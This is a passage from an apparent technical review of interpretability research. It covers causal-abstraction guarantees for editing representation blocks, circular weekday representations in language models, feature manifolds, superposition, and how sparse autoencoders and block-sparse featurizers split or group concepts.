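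### When an edit keeps its meaning

Suppose two networks recover the same blocks but arrange the numbers inside them differently. Zaghw and colleagues examined when an edit to a whole block has the same meaning in both. They use constructive causal abstraction, a link between two causal models. The low-level model, L, describes how the coordinates affect one another, and the high-level model, H, does the same for the concepts. The link has to satisfy three conditions:

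- Each concept has its own block of coordinates, and a fixed rule computes the concept's value from that block alone. Some coordinates may belong to no concept.
- Setting a whole block to fixed numbers corresponds to setting its concept to the value that the rule gives.
- Both models agree on the consequences of every such intervention.

Written as an equation, the last condition is

τ(Solve(L^I)) = Solve(H^ω(I))

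L^I is the low-level model after intervention I, and Solve finds the states consistent with all of a model's rules. τ translates coordinate states into concept values, and ω translates interventions.

In the glowing metal example, a representation might store temperature as the sum of two coordinates, a + b, and glow as a third coordinate, c. The low-level rule is c = a + b, and the high-level rule is that glow equals temperature, in suitable units. Setting (a, b) to (1, 2) gives c = 3, which translates to a temperature of 3 and a glow of 3. Setting the temperature to 3 in the high-level model gives the same result. If the low-level rule were c = a, then (1, 2) and (3, 0) would both mean a temperature of 3 but produce glows of 1 and 3, so no high-level rule could match both.

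Theorem 1 concerns any invertible change T of the whole representation. T preserves every constructive causal abstraction built on the given blocks if and only if

T = σ ∘ D

where D changes each block by its own invertible map and σ only moves coordinates to new places. Preserving an abstraction means that each concept still depends on one block and that setting the block is still a fixed setting. People also have to update their records of which coordinates belong to which concept and how to compute it.

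Such changes are safe because anyone can recover a concept by moving the coordinates back, undoing the block's map and applying the old rule, and none of these steps uses another block. For the converse, Zaghw and colleagues consider the abstraction in which each concept is the complete value of its block. If T preserves this abstraction, each old block can be computed from one new block, and T must have acted on each block separately.

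The allowed changes include everything that independent subspace analysis and additive decoders leave undetermined. Under those guarantees, it is therefore safe to edit whole blocks, even when it is not safe to edit single coordinates.

### A setting that turns into a copy

The smallest example of unsafe mixing has two coordinates, X₁ and X₂, each 0 or 1 and each a block by itself. The new code keeps the second coordinate but replaces the first with X₁ ⊕ X₂ (XOR), which is 1 if the two values differ and 0 if they are equal. The table shows what happens in both codes when someone sets X₁ to 0.

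| Old code | New code | Old code after setting X₁ to 0 | New code after the same edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |

The edit always writes 0 into the first coordinate of the old code, but in the new code it copies the second coordinate's value, 0 or 1, into the first. Reading X₁ now also requires both coordinates, so neither concept has its own block.

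The hue-mixed code has the same fault. Setting x to 3 without changing the hue means setting the first coordinate to 3 + 10 hue and the second to 3 − 10 hue, so the right numbers depend on the object's current hue. In the rotated code, a new position corresponds to the same two numbers whatever the hue.

The theorem covers all abstractions on the given blocks at once, so a change that breaks some of them may preserve others. Zaghw and colleagues give an example with four coordinates in two blocks, {X₁, X₂} and {X₃, X₄}. The two concepts are X₁ ⊕ X₂ and X₃ ⊕ X₄, which indicate whether the values in each block differ. The change replaces X₁ with X₁ ⊕ X₃ and X₂ with X₂ ⊕ X₃, so information from the second block enters the first. Both values in the first block flip when X₃ is 1 and stay the same when it is 0, so whether they differ does not change. A person can therefore still read the first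 concept from the first block alone.

The paper concludes that this abstraction survives, but its calculation covers only reading the concepts. Under the paper's rule for translating interventions, setting X₁ and X₂ to 0 becomes copying X₃ into the first two coordinates, as in the smaller example. Someone interested only in the concept could instead write 0 into both and get the same value for it, as long as the second block does not respond to the first. Cross-block mixing can therefore be harmless for one coarse concept while ruining a finer one.

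### Moving edits between trained networks

Zaghw and colleagues tested block edits on simulated data. Each example consists of ten numbers that depend on two pairs of factors, (s₁, u₁) and (s₂, u₂). Each example is the sum of the two pairs' contributions, as additive decoders require. The concepts are s₁ and s₂, while u₁ and u₂ are unnamed details.

The researchers trained a reference autoencoder and ten others, each with two blocks of two coordinates. They kept only those with a normalised reconstruction error of at most 0.01, where always guessing the average scores 1. The reference and four of the others passed, and the other six had errors of about 0.10.

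To change s₁, the researchers used a rule fitted on labelled examples to find the nearest setting of the reference network's block that has the new value. A second fitted map translated this setting into the matching block of another network, whose decoder produced the output. They compared this output with the correct one, in which only s₁ changes. They edited s₂ in the same way.

| Network | Reconstruction error | Error after editing s₁ | Error after editing s₂ |
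|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.0073 | 0.0074 | 0.0074 |
| The four others | 0.0078–0.0079 | 0.0093–0.0119 | 0.0103–0.0110 |

Most of the remaining error was therefore present before any edit. The test was easy, though, because the networks had the same additive structure as the data. The four successes also don't show how to get a usable network, and more than half of the attempts failed to produce one.

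The theorem leaves open which setting to use for an edit, and the nearest-setting rule can give different results depending on how a network stores the coordinates. Suppose one network stores the pair as (s, u) and another as (s, s + u). For s = 0 and u = 0.5, both contain (0, 0.5). Changing s to 1 and moving as little as possible gives (1, 0.5) in both. In the first network u is still 0.5, but in the second it has become −0.5. Both edits give the concept s the right value, but the second also changes u, which a person might care about. The researchers avoided this by choosing the setting once, in the reference network, and translating it for the others.

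### Blocks that work but that nobody can read

The theorem allows any invertible map inside a block. Suppose x and y each run from 1 to 10, and a network shuffles the 100 possible pairs at random. The position (3, 4) might become (9, 1), and (4, 4) might become (2, 7). A program with the full list can still move the object reliably, without changing its colour, by looking up the pair for the new position and setting both coordinates. But when the object moves one step to the right, a person sees the pair change from (9, 1) to (2, 7) and can't predict the next one.

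The theorem leaves out condition D2's requirement that a person can simulate the map, so preserved causal meaning is a weaker property than readability. It is enough for a program that edits a network through a translation table, but not for a doctor who wants to understand the numbers on a screen. The theorem also doesn't cover edits to part of a block. For example, raising only the first coordinate of the shuffled pair could move the object anywhere.

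Trained networks may not use all of this freedom. In the autoencoder experiment, a linear rule applied to each block explained more than 99.9% of the variation in its concept. Von Kügelgen and colleagues likewise found that linear regression on the learned code explained 98% of the variation in the content of their simulated data, though their theorems allow far more complicated codes. But both results come from small networks and simulated numbers, so they are weak evidence about what large networks do with real pictures.

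The theorem also assumes that the blocks, their links to the concepts and an exact abstraction are already given. Both causal models must be deterministic, and every edit must set one or more whole blocks to fixed values. Distributed alignment search, a 2024 method by Geiger and colleagues, can help look for suitable blocks. It searches for a rotation of a network's representation that puts each concept in its own subspace. Zaghw and colleagues list finding the blocks and their links to concepts among the main open problems, along with extending the theorem to random and approximate models. They also want to test such edits in real networks, where there is no exact correct output for comparison.

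## Days of the week in language models

The editing experiments used small networks whose designers fixed the blocks in advance. Nobody builds blocks for named concepts into large language models, but researchers have found some there. In the best-known case, several models represent the days of the week as points around a circle.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. At every layer, it computes a representation of each token. In Mistral 7B, this representation is a list of 4,096 numbers. A coordinate here is the representation's value along a chosen direction in the space of these lists.

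### The linear representation hypothesis

According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents each feature as a direction. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, whether or not people have a name for it. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) credit a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues with popularizing the term "linear representation hypothesis". They counted two new papers that used the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

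Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, separate two claims within the hypothesis. One is that every feature lies along a single line. The other is that a representation is the sum of the few features present in the input. The paper disputes only the claim about single lines. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, write the wider version as

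Ψ(x) = Σ_f ρ_f(x) v_f(x)

Here Ψ(x) is the representation of input x, ρ_f(x) is the strength of feature f, and v_f(x) is a unit vector in that feature's subspace. If every feature is one-dimensional, the vector for "day of the week" always points the same way and can only indicate that the text mentions a day. If features can have more dimensions, the vector can point one way for Monday and another for Tuesday.

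Tests of the hypothesis depend on how researchers define the feature. Lee and colleagues recount a study of a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear classifiers distinguished black pieces from white ones with 62–75% accuracy, but distinguished the current player's pieces from the opponent's with 99% accuracy. Researchers who fail to find a direction may therefore have looked for the wrong concept.

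### When a feature cannot be split

A feature with two coordinates might just be two simpler features plotted together. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift divides its coordinates into parts a and b that meet either of two conditions:

- **Separable.** The parts are independent, so p(a, b) = p(a) p(b). The latitude and longitude of places might be an example.
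- **Mixture.** The inputs fall into two sets that do not overlap, and in one of them b is always zero. In symbols, p(a, b) = w p₁(a) δ(b) + (1 − w) p₂(a, b), where w is the share of inputs in that set and δ(b) puts all their probability at b = 0. A code with one coordinate per breed of dog is an example.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it in either way. Real data rarely meets such conditions exactly, so the paper replaces them with two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the parts over all rotations:

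S(f) = min I(a; b)

For a feature with two coordinates, the researchers try 1,000 rotations. For each one, they sort the points into a 40-by-40 grid and calculate how much a point's row reveals about its column. A low score for any rotation means that it makes the coordinates nearly independent.

The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit into a thin band across the plane:

M_ε(f) = max P(|v · f + c| < ε √E[(v · f + c)²])

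The direction v and the shift c set the band's position. With ε = 0.1, the band's half-width is a tenth of the points' typical (root-mean-square) distance from its centre line. Gradient descent adjusts v and c in small steps to fit as many points as possible inside the band. A high score means that many inputs leave one direction unused.

Seven equally common points, evenly spaced on a circle, do well on both measures. Whatever the angle of an axis, a point's coordinate along it gives at least 1.95 of the 2.81 bits needed to identify the point. No band holds more than two of the seven points, so the mixture index is 0.29. If two features shared a plane but never occurred together, and each was present half the time, a band along one axis would hold at least half the points.

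This test would split the position block of the sprite images into x and y, because the two vary independently in those images. Engels and colleagues also doubt that latitude and longitude belong to one feature. Concepts that vary independently can therefore be semantically compatible without forming an irreducible feature.

### Circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B

Engels and colleagues searched for candidates using sparse autoencoders, in which each feature is a learned direction. An autoencoder tends to represent a circle with many directions spread around it. Two directions could cover the circle, but both would have to be active for nearly every point, which the training penalises. Neighbouring directions are similar, so the researchers grouped similar directions, rebuilt the representations from one group at a time, and scored the results.

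The researchers scored 1,000 groups in GPT-2 small. Weekdays ranked 9th, years of the twentieth century 15th, and months 28th. The researchers had already picked out these three groups by eye, so the ranking is better evidence that the test works than that it can discover such groups alone. Weekdays and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B. The researchers found few other interpretable groups and could not explain why there were so few.

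### Reading the day from two coordinates

Suppose Monday is at angle 0 and each day adds 360/7 ≈ 51.4 degrees. The two coordinates of a day are the cosine and sine of its angle.

| Day | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 51.4° | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | 102.9° | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | 154.3° | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | 205.7° | −0.90 | −0.43 |
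| Saturday | 257.1° | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 308.6° | 0.62 | −0.78 |

Three days after Monday is at 154.3 degrees, which is Thursday. Five days after Saturday is at 514.3 degrees. Subtracting a full turn gives 154.3 degrees, which is Thursday again.

The cosine alone can't identify the day, because it is 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday. The sine is different for every day, but from lowest to highest the order is Saturday, Sunday, Friday, Monday, Thursday, Tuesday, Wednesday. Someone reading only the sine would have the same trouble as with the scrambled scale for size. Together, the two coordinates identify each day and place it between the days before and after it.

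This kind of mixing spreads one concept, the day, over a block of two coordinates, much as Ridgeway and Mozer's example represents an object's orientation by its sine and cosine. The circle is therefore evidence against requiring one coordinate per concept, but it does not by itself show that several concepts may share a block. Showing that would require a readable block that combines concepts people can name separately, such as x and y.

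### Changing the day inside the model

Engels and colleagues next asked whether models use the circles. They tested three models on 49 questions about weekdays, such as "Two days from Monday is", and 144 about months.

| Model | Weekdays correct | Months correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

Random guessing would give about 7 and 12 correct answers, so GPT-2 has the circles but can't do the arithmetic.

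In the other two models, the researchers edited the representation of the starting day or month. They fitted a linear map from the representation's five main components to a circle with each day at its proper angle. To change Monday to Thursday, they set the two circular coordinates to Thursday's values and replaced the rest of the representation with its average over all the questions. If the edit works, the model completes "Two days from Monday is" with "Saturday" instead of "Wednesday".

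In early layers, this edit had almost the same effect as copying in the other day's whole representation. It usually worked better than copying only the five main components and leaving the rest unchanged.

The circle from the sparse autoencoder worked too. After an edit at layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the model's score for the new answer exceeded its score for the old one by 2.01 on average, compared with 2.58 for the fitted circle. These gaps make the new answer about 7 and 13 times as probable as the old one, respectively. When the same two circles, found at layer 8, were used to edit layer 6, the autoencoder's circle gave a gap of 2.32, but the fitted one left the two answers about equal.

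These edits set both coordinates together. Changing only Tuesday's cosine to Thursday's value would give (−0.90, 0.78), which lies at 139 degrees, between Wednesday and Thursday. When the researchers set the coordinates to points on and off the circle, Mistral's answers depended on the angle, which suggests that the angle encodes the day.

The experiment shows that the circle can carry the starting day into the calculation, but it doesn't show that the model adds days by moving around the circle. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites work by Feucht and colleagues as evidence that a model can represent a cyclic concept as a circle without using the circle to compute. According to the title of that work, Llama uses base-10 addition.

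### Seven points or a continuous ring?

If the circle represents time continuously, a point between Tuesday and Wednesday should mean something like Tuesday night. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral 7B. The words "very early" moved the representation of a day towards the day before, and "very late" moved it towards the day after.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) drew a smooth curve through the average representations of the seven days in Llama 3.1 8B. They then moved the representation from one day to another in small steps. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most probable answer changed to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along a straight line, probability jumped between non-neighbouring days. On the ideal circle, the midpoint of the line from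 Monday to Thursday is (0.05, 0.22), which is close to the centre and far from every day.

Wurgaft and colleagues also compared distances inside the model with distances between its output probabilities. For weekdays, the correlation was 0.99 when they measured along the curve and 0.89 when they measured in straight lines. For months, the figures were 0.89 and 0.53.

Gupta and colleagues found that the smooth change depends on where one intervenes. Wurgaft and colleagues had edited layer 28, close to the output. When Gupta and colleagues moved the representation around the ring at layer 2, the output hardly changed near each day and changed rapidly in between. They then looked for anything that might occupy the gaps:

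- **Time of day.** Clock times shifted a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving a day halfway to its neighbour changed the hour that the model predicted for an event by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it equally far along a separate early–late direction changed the hour by between one and two hours.
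- **Uncertainty.** Sentences that were unsure between two days did not put the representation between them. It moved towards the centre of the ring, along the line for one of the days.
- **Ordinary text.** The words before a weekday shifted all seven days together. After the researchers subtracted this common shift, the days formed seven separate clusters.

A person can therefore still read the day from the angle, but an angle between two days probably has no meaning. Gupta and colleagues caution that a continuous concept such as colour might behave differently, because weekdays are discrete. They also don't know how reliably low sensitivity to small changes identifies naturally occurring representations.

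The time-of-day result is also evidence about which concepts share a block. In Llama, 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the weekdays, so the model represents the hour and the day almost entirely separately. People might well group these two concepts, since both concern when something happens.

### Colours, years and line lengths

Researchers call such a curve or surface a feature manifold. Modell and colleagues describe a feature as a set of possible values with distances between them, and assume that each value has its own direction in the representation. Under this assumption, a continuous cycle should form a loop and seven discrete values should form seven points, which matches what Gupta and colleagues found.

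In an OpenAI model that turns text into vectors, the names of colours formed a loop in the order of the colour wheel. In GPT-2, the years from 1900 to 1999 formed a bent curve, and their order along the curve had a rank correlation of more than 0.99 with their chronological order.

Curving a representation makes more quantities available from a weighted sum of its coordinates. Suppose a value z lies between 0 and 1. If z is the only coordinate, a weighted sum can only rise or fall steadily as z increases. If the coordinates are (z, z²), which trace a curve, the weighted sum z − z² is largest at z = 0.5 and can be used to identify values near the middle.

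A bent curve can still preserve distances. Let g be the rule that gives the cosine similarity of two nearby values from the square of the distance between them. Modell and colleagues prove that if the same g holds everywhere along the feature, then

L(γ) = √(−2g′(0)) · L(η)

where η is a path through the feature's values, γ is the matching path through the representation, and L is length. Steps of equal size in the concept then have equal length along the curve. For a perfect circle, with distance measured as an angle in radians, g′(0) is −½ and the two lengths are equal.

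Colour combines hue, saturation and brightness, but Modell and colleagues removed colours with low saturation or high brightness and compared the loop with hue alone. Their result is therefore another case of one concept spread over several coordinates, not a test of several concepts in one block.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. If the limit is 50 characters and the line already has 42, "tin" fits after a space but "aluminum" does not. The model therefore has to keep track of how many characters are already in the line.

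A single direction predicted this number with an R² of 0.985. But the average representations for each count from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95% of their variation. Replacing only this six-dimensional part with the average for another count changed where the model broke the line. A direction that predicts a concept accurately may therefore capture only part of a larger block.

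Statistical patterns in text can explain some of these shapes. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, 2026) report that how often two months appear together depends only on the time between them. They prove that this symmetry shapes the geometry of word embeddings, which are vectors that represent single words. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, 2026) extend the argument to other symmetries and use it to explain why language models represent celestial objects on a sphere. A circle can therefore reflect patterns in the training text whether or not the model uses it to calculate.

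### The case for single directions

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah responds to the weekday circles by arguing that "linear" should not mean "one-dimensional". He calls a representation linear if features add together when they occur together, and making a feature stronger lengthens its vector without changing the direction. A circle can satisfy both conditions. Olah considers these properties more important than whether each feature has one dimension, and expects most existing methods to need little change.

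He also points out that every point on a manifold defines a ray from the origin with a fixed meaning. In the ideal circle, the ray for Tuesday points along (0.62, 0.78). Projecting each day onto this direction gives 1 for Tuesday, 0.62 for Monday and Wednesday, and negative values for the other four days. Checking whether the day is Tuesday therefore takes only one direction, with a threshold of 0.8, although that direction combines both coordinates.

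The evidence from Gupta and colleagues strengthens the case for single directions here because it points to seven specific rays, whereas a continuous circle has infinitely many, none more natural than the others. Their uncertainty result also fits Olah's account of strength, since a less certain day has a shorter arrow in nearly the same direction.

The angles between the rays show that Wednesday comes between Tuesday and Thursday, which seven separate labels would leave out. Gurnee and colleagues describe the same trade-off for character counts. Their sparse method found ten features, each active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. Interpolating between the two or three active features reproduced the curve closely.

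Gurnee and colleagues regard the features and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing. Researchers can find the features without knowing what to look for, but the features break one quantity into many pieces, which they call a "complexity tax". The curve is simpler, but researchers could draw it only because they already knew that the quantity was a character count. Newer tools learn groups of directions instead of single ones. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) report that the visual concepts they recovered typically had two to four dimensions.

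## Single directions and blocks in sparse autoencoders

Engels and colleagues found the weekday circles with sparse autoencoders, which are designed to find a separate direction for each concept. Researchers turned to these tools because individual neurons in large networks are often polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. But a sparse autoencoder can also break up a concept that belongs together, so some researchers now look for blocks of directions instead.

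### Three features in two coordinates

Suppose a layer has only two neurons, but the network needs to represent three unrelated features of a text: whether it is in French, whether it mentions a nose, and whether it contains computer code. The network can give each feature its own direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two.

| Feature present, at strength 1 | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
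| French | 1 | 0 |
| Nose | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Computer code | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Both neurons are polysemantic. The first neuron's activation rises for French and falls for noses and computer code, while the second's rises for noses and falls for computer code. This is superposition, the same kind of cross-block mixing as in the earlier pentagon example.

If French is the only feature present in a text, measuring along the three directions gives 1 for French and −0.5 for the other two, and setting negative values to zero correctly leaves only French. If the French text also mentions a nose, the neurons' activations are (0.5, 0.87), and both features measure 0.5 instead of 1. If all three features are present, they cancel out and the activations are (0, 0), the same as when none is present.

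### Mixing with room to spare

Neurons can also mix features when there is enough room for all of them. One example is a small network trained on modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2. The network represented each number by angles and added the angles. It used two frequencies, so one angle turned faster than the other as the number increased. Each frequency needs a cosine and a sine, so both fit exactly into the network's four coordinates, but every coordinate still mixed the two frequencies.

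Changing the axes by multiplying the coordinates by a suitable matrix undoes this blend exactly and separates the frequencies. The matrix is its own inverse, so applying it to the next layer's weights as well leaves the network's answers unchanged. Nearly all of those weights were close to 1 or −1 before the change, and many are zero after it, which makes the layer much easier to interpret.

With two coordinates, such a matrix turns (p, q) into ((p + q)/√2, (p − q)/√2). For example, it turns (3, 1) into (2.83, 1.41), and applying it again gives (3, 1). The rotated code uses the same calculation, apart from a sign.

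One possible cause is that training rewards larger output scores. Under cross-entropy, a common training objective, a network that already scores the right answers highest can usually reduce its loss by scaling up all its scores. If no weight can exceed 1, two layers that keep the coordinates separate can at most return (3, 1) unchanged. But if each layer computes (p + q, p − q), the first turns (3, 1) into (4, 2), and the second unmixes the coordinates to give (6, 2), twice the original.

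However, weight decay, a common way to keep weights small, penalises the sum of their squares instead of capping each weight. An unmixed layer that multiplies both coordinates by √2 has the same sum of squares as the mixing layer, and two such layers double the signal, just as two mixing layers do. Weight decay alone therefore doesn't explain why the network mixed its frequencies.

In this network, finding the right axes is enough to separate the features. When three features share two coordinates, no change of axes can separate them, because a plane has at most two directions at right angles to each other. Separating them requires more coordinates.

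### One direction per concept

A sparse autoencoder produces such a list. It turns a network's representation x into many numbers, called latents, most of which are zero for any given input, and then reconstructs x from them. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write the two steps as

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

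Here f is the list of latents and x̂ is the reconstruction. The function σ prevents negative values and keeps most latents at zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction that belongs to one latent, and the whole set of directions is called the dictionary. Training adjusts the matrices W and the constant shifts b to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

The first term measures the reconstruction error. S(f) penalises active latents, often by adding up their values, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Some versions have no penalty and instead keep a fixed number of the largest latents.

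The three-feature example shows why reconstruction alone isn't enough to identify the right latents. The three directions add up to zero, so the latents (1, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 1) both reconstruct the neuron values (1, 0) perfectly. Only (1, 0, 0) correctly describes a text that is French and nothing else. Its values add up to 1 rather than 4, so it has the lower penalty.

Researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would reveal a network's true list of features. Leask and colleagues call such a list canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that none of its features can be split into simpler ones.

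### Larger dictionaries find different features

One reason for doubt is feature splitting, in which a latent in a small dictionary corresponds to several narrower latents in a larger one. Leask and colleagues describe a case from 2023 in which a small dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of writing data as text. A larger dictionary had three, for letters, digits and encoded characters within base64.

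Larger dictionaries can also combine features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents are enough, one for each colour and shape, and a blue square activates two of them. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for every combination, so a blue square activates only one. If the directions for "blue" and "square" have length 1 and are at right angles, the two separate latents each need a value of 1, for a total of 2. A single "blue square" latent needs a value of √2, or about 1.41. The sparsity penalty is therefore lower for the combination, whether it counts active latents or adds up their values.

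So a method designed to separate concepts can mix colour with shape. A person can still interpret the "blue square" latent, because its activation tells them both the colour and the shape. But there is no longer a latent for "blue", so turning every blue object red takes three separate edits, one for each shape.

Leask and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice using eight sparse autoencoders trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents. They added latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If a latent improved the reconstruction, the smaller dictionary had lacked some of its information. If it made the reconstruction worse, the smaller dictionary already held similar information, and adding the latent counted it twice.

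Some latents in the dictionary of 1,536, such as one for the phrase "make sure", were unlike any in the dictionary of 768. Others closely resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary at once, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square".

To take such latents apart, the researchers trained a second sparse autoencoder to rebuild each direction in a dictionary of 49,152 latents from a few of 2,304 more basic directions. A latent for Albert Einstein split into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given a description of the parts, the language model GPT-4o-mini picked the original latent from five descriptions 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

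The parts explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, so the latents may contain much that this decomposition missed. The study covered only two language models and did not include very large dictionaries. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. They advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and use the one that suits their task, so how finely to divide the concepts remains a choice, as it does with blocks.

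### Testing several concepts at once

Researchers usually test a latent by checking whether it responds to one concept and whether changing it affects that concept. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested several concepts together. They generated 382,459 training sentences from a grammar and labelled each with four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They also controlled how often two values occurred together. For example, they could repeat positive sentences about science until sentiment and domain were strongly correlated.

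The team trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the representations of two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. The latents looked well separated on an extended version of DCI: most were informative about a single concept, and simple classifiers could recover all four concepts almost perfectly. But each concept was spread over many latents, and a classifier generally needed about ten of them to perform best. Having many latents may also inflate the disentanglement score, since Joshi and colleagues found that it rises as coordinates are added to an equally mixed code.

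Mueller and colleagues then edited the latents, which researchers call steering. For each value of each concept, such as "science", they took the latent that correlated with it most strongly and set it to five times its highest value in the training data. A classifier at the model's last layer measured how much the edit changed the log-odds of every value. The selectivity of an edit is

|change in the intended value| / Σ |change in each value of the other concepts|

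Suppose steering the latent for "positive" changes the log-odds of "positive" by 2, of "science" by 1, and of "past" and "present" by 0.5 each. The selectivity is then 2/(1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1. An edit with no side effects would have infinite selectivity. The table gives the average selectivity for three kinds of sparse autoencoder when the correlation between two concept values was weak (0.1) or strong (0.9). Top-K autoencoders keep a fixed number of latents, and SSAEs learn from the differences between pairs of sentences.

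| Autoencoder | Pythia, weak | Pythia, strong | Gemma, weak | Gemma, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU (standard) | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| SSAE | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

On average, the side effects added up to more than the intended effect in every case. The selectivity score looks somewhat worse than the actual effect because it sums many side effects. When someone steers "science", for example, the other three concepts have seven values between them, so a selectivity of 0.25 would mean that the average side effect was 4/7, or 57%, of the intended change, which is still far from a clean edit. Some individual latents did better, with selectivity up to 1.29.

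Correlated training data did not explain the problem, since the side effects were also large when the correlation was weak. Interactions between latents did not explain it either, because steering two latents together produced almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.98 in every case.

The hue-mixed code shows how both findings can be true. Raising either of its first two coordinates changes both position and colour, so neither controls a single concept. But the coordinates don't interact, since raising both has exactly the combined effect of the two separate edits.

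Mueller and colleagues suggest that the latents that detect a concept may differ from those that control how the model uses it, as Arad and colleagues had found earlier. If so, a person could correctly read "science" from a latent and still be unable to change the domain by editing it. Side effects may be smaller in ordinary use, because the experiment used artificial sentences with only four concepts and made the drastic edit of setting a latent to five times its maximum.

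### Blocks instead of single directions

As the weekday circles showed, a method that can only find single directions splits a curved concept across many latents. Fel and colleagues therefore model each concept as a low-dimensional region instead of a single direction. They assume that a representation is the sum of points from the regions of a few active concepts, one point per concept. For example, the representation of a rabbit picture might combine a point from the region for ears and a point from the region for faces.

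Their block-sparse featurizers divide the list of numbers z into G blocks of b numbers each. For each input, only a few blocks are active, but an active block may use all of its numbers. Under some assumptions about how often blocks are active and what values they take, the most probable code minimises

½‖x − zD‖² + λ · (number of active blocks)

where D contains the directions of all the blocks. An ordinary sparse autoencoder is roughly the special case b = 1.

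The strength of a block is its length, √(z₁² + z₂² + …). A block of two containing (3, 4) has a strength of 5, and it still has a strength of 5 after any rotation of its axes. The method therefore has no preferred axes within a block. Fel and colleagues built three variants:

- **Vanilla.** The encoder and decoder learn separately, and only the k strongest blocks stay active.
- **Grassmannian.** The directions within each block must be at right angles and have length 1. The encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, multiplied by one learned number. Again, only the k strongest blocks stay active.
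- **Group Lasso.** Each block shrinks by a fixed length θ and becomes zero if it is shorter than that. With θ = 1, the block (3, 4) becomes (2.4, 3.2), and the block (0.3, 0.4) becomes (0, 0). A penalty on the lengths of the blocks keeps most of them inactive.

Unlike ordinary sparse autoencoders, all three allow negative numbers. Without them, a block could cover only part of a circle around the origin.

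Fel and colleagues first used artificial data with 128 known concepts in 128 dimensions. Half the concepts were single directions, and the rest were shapes such as circles, spheres and spirals. Each example was the sum of four concepts. The researchers matched each concept to one block and measured how much of the concept's variation the block reconstructed. The three variants of the block-sparse featurizer scored between 0.93 and 0.97, compared with 0.53 for an ordinary sparse autoencoder, even though the autoencoder could use as many directions as each concept required. But the data followed the featurizers' assumptions exactly, so the test shows that the method works when those assumptions hold, but doesn't show whether they hold in real networks.

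### Counting the bits

On real networks, nobody knows the true concepts, and reconstruction error can't decide between methods because larger blocks always reduce it. Fel and colleagues instead compared how many bits each method needs to describe a representation to a given accuracy:

L = log₂ C(G, k) + L(code) + L(residual) + L(dictionary)/N

C(G, k) is the number of ways to choose k active blocks from G, so its logarithm is the number of bits needed to specify which blocks are active. The other terms count the bits for the numbers in those blocks, the remaining error, and the dictionary itself, whose bits are shared among N examples.

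Blocks save bits mainly in recording which directions are active. Choosing 8 of 4,096 blocks takes about 81 bits. If each block contains three directions, choosing the same 24 directions individually from all 12,288 would take about 247 bits. Larger blocks also reduce the error, but they need more bits for the coefficients inside them. An ordinary sparse autoencoder can do better if a concept needs only one direction, because it records one coefficient instead of three each time the concept appears.

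The researchers tested the method on DINOv3, a vision network that learns from unlabeled images. They first added rounding errors to its representations and found that performance on classification and segmentation (dividing a picture into objects) barely dropped until about 20% of the variation was lost. At that level of loss, the Grassmannian variant always needed fewer bits to describe the representations with blocks than with single directions, and it needed the fewest with blocks of two to four directions.

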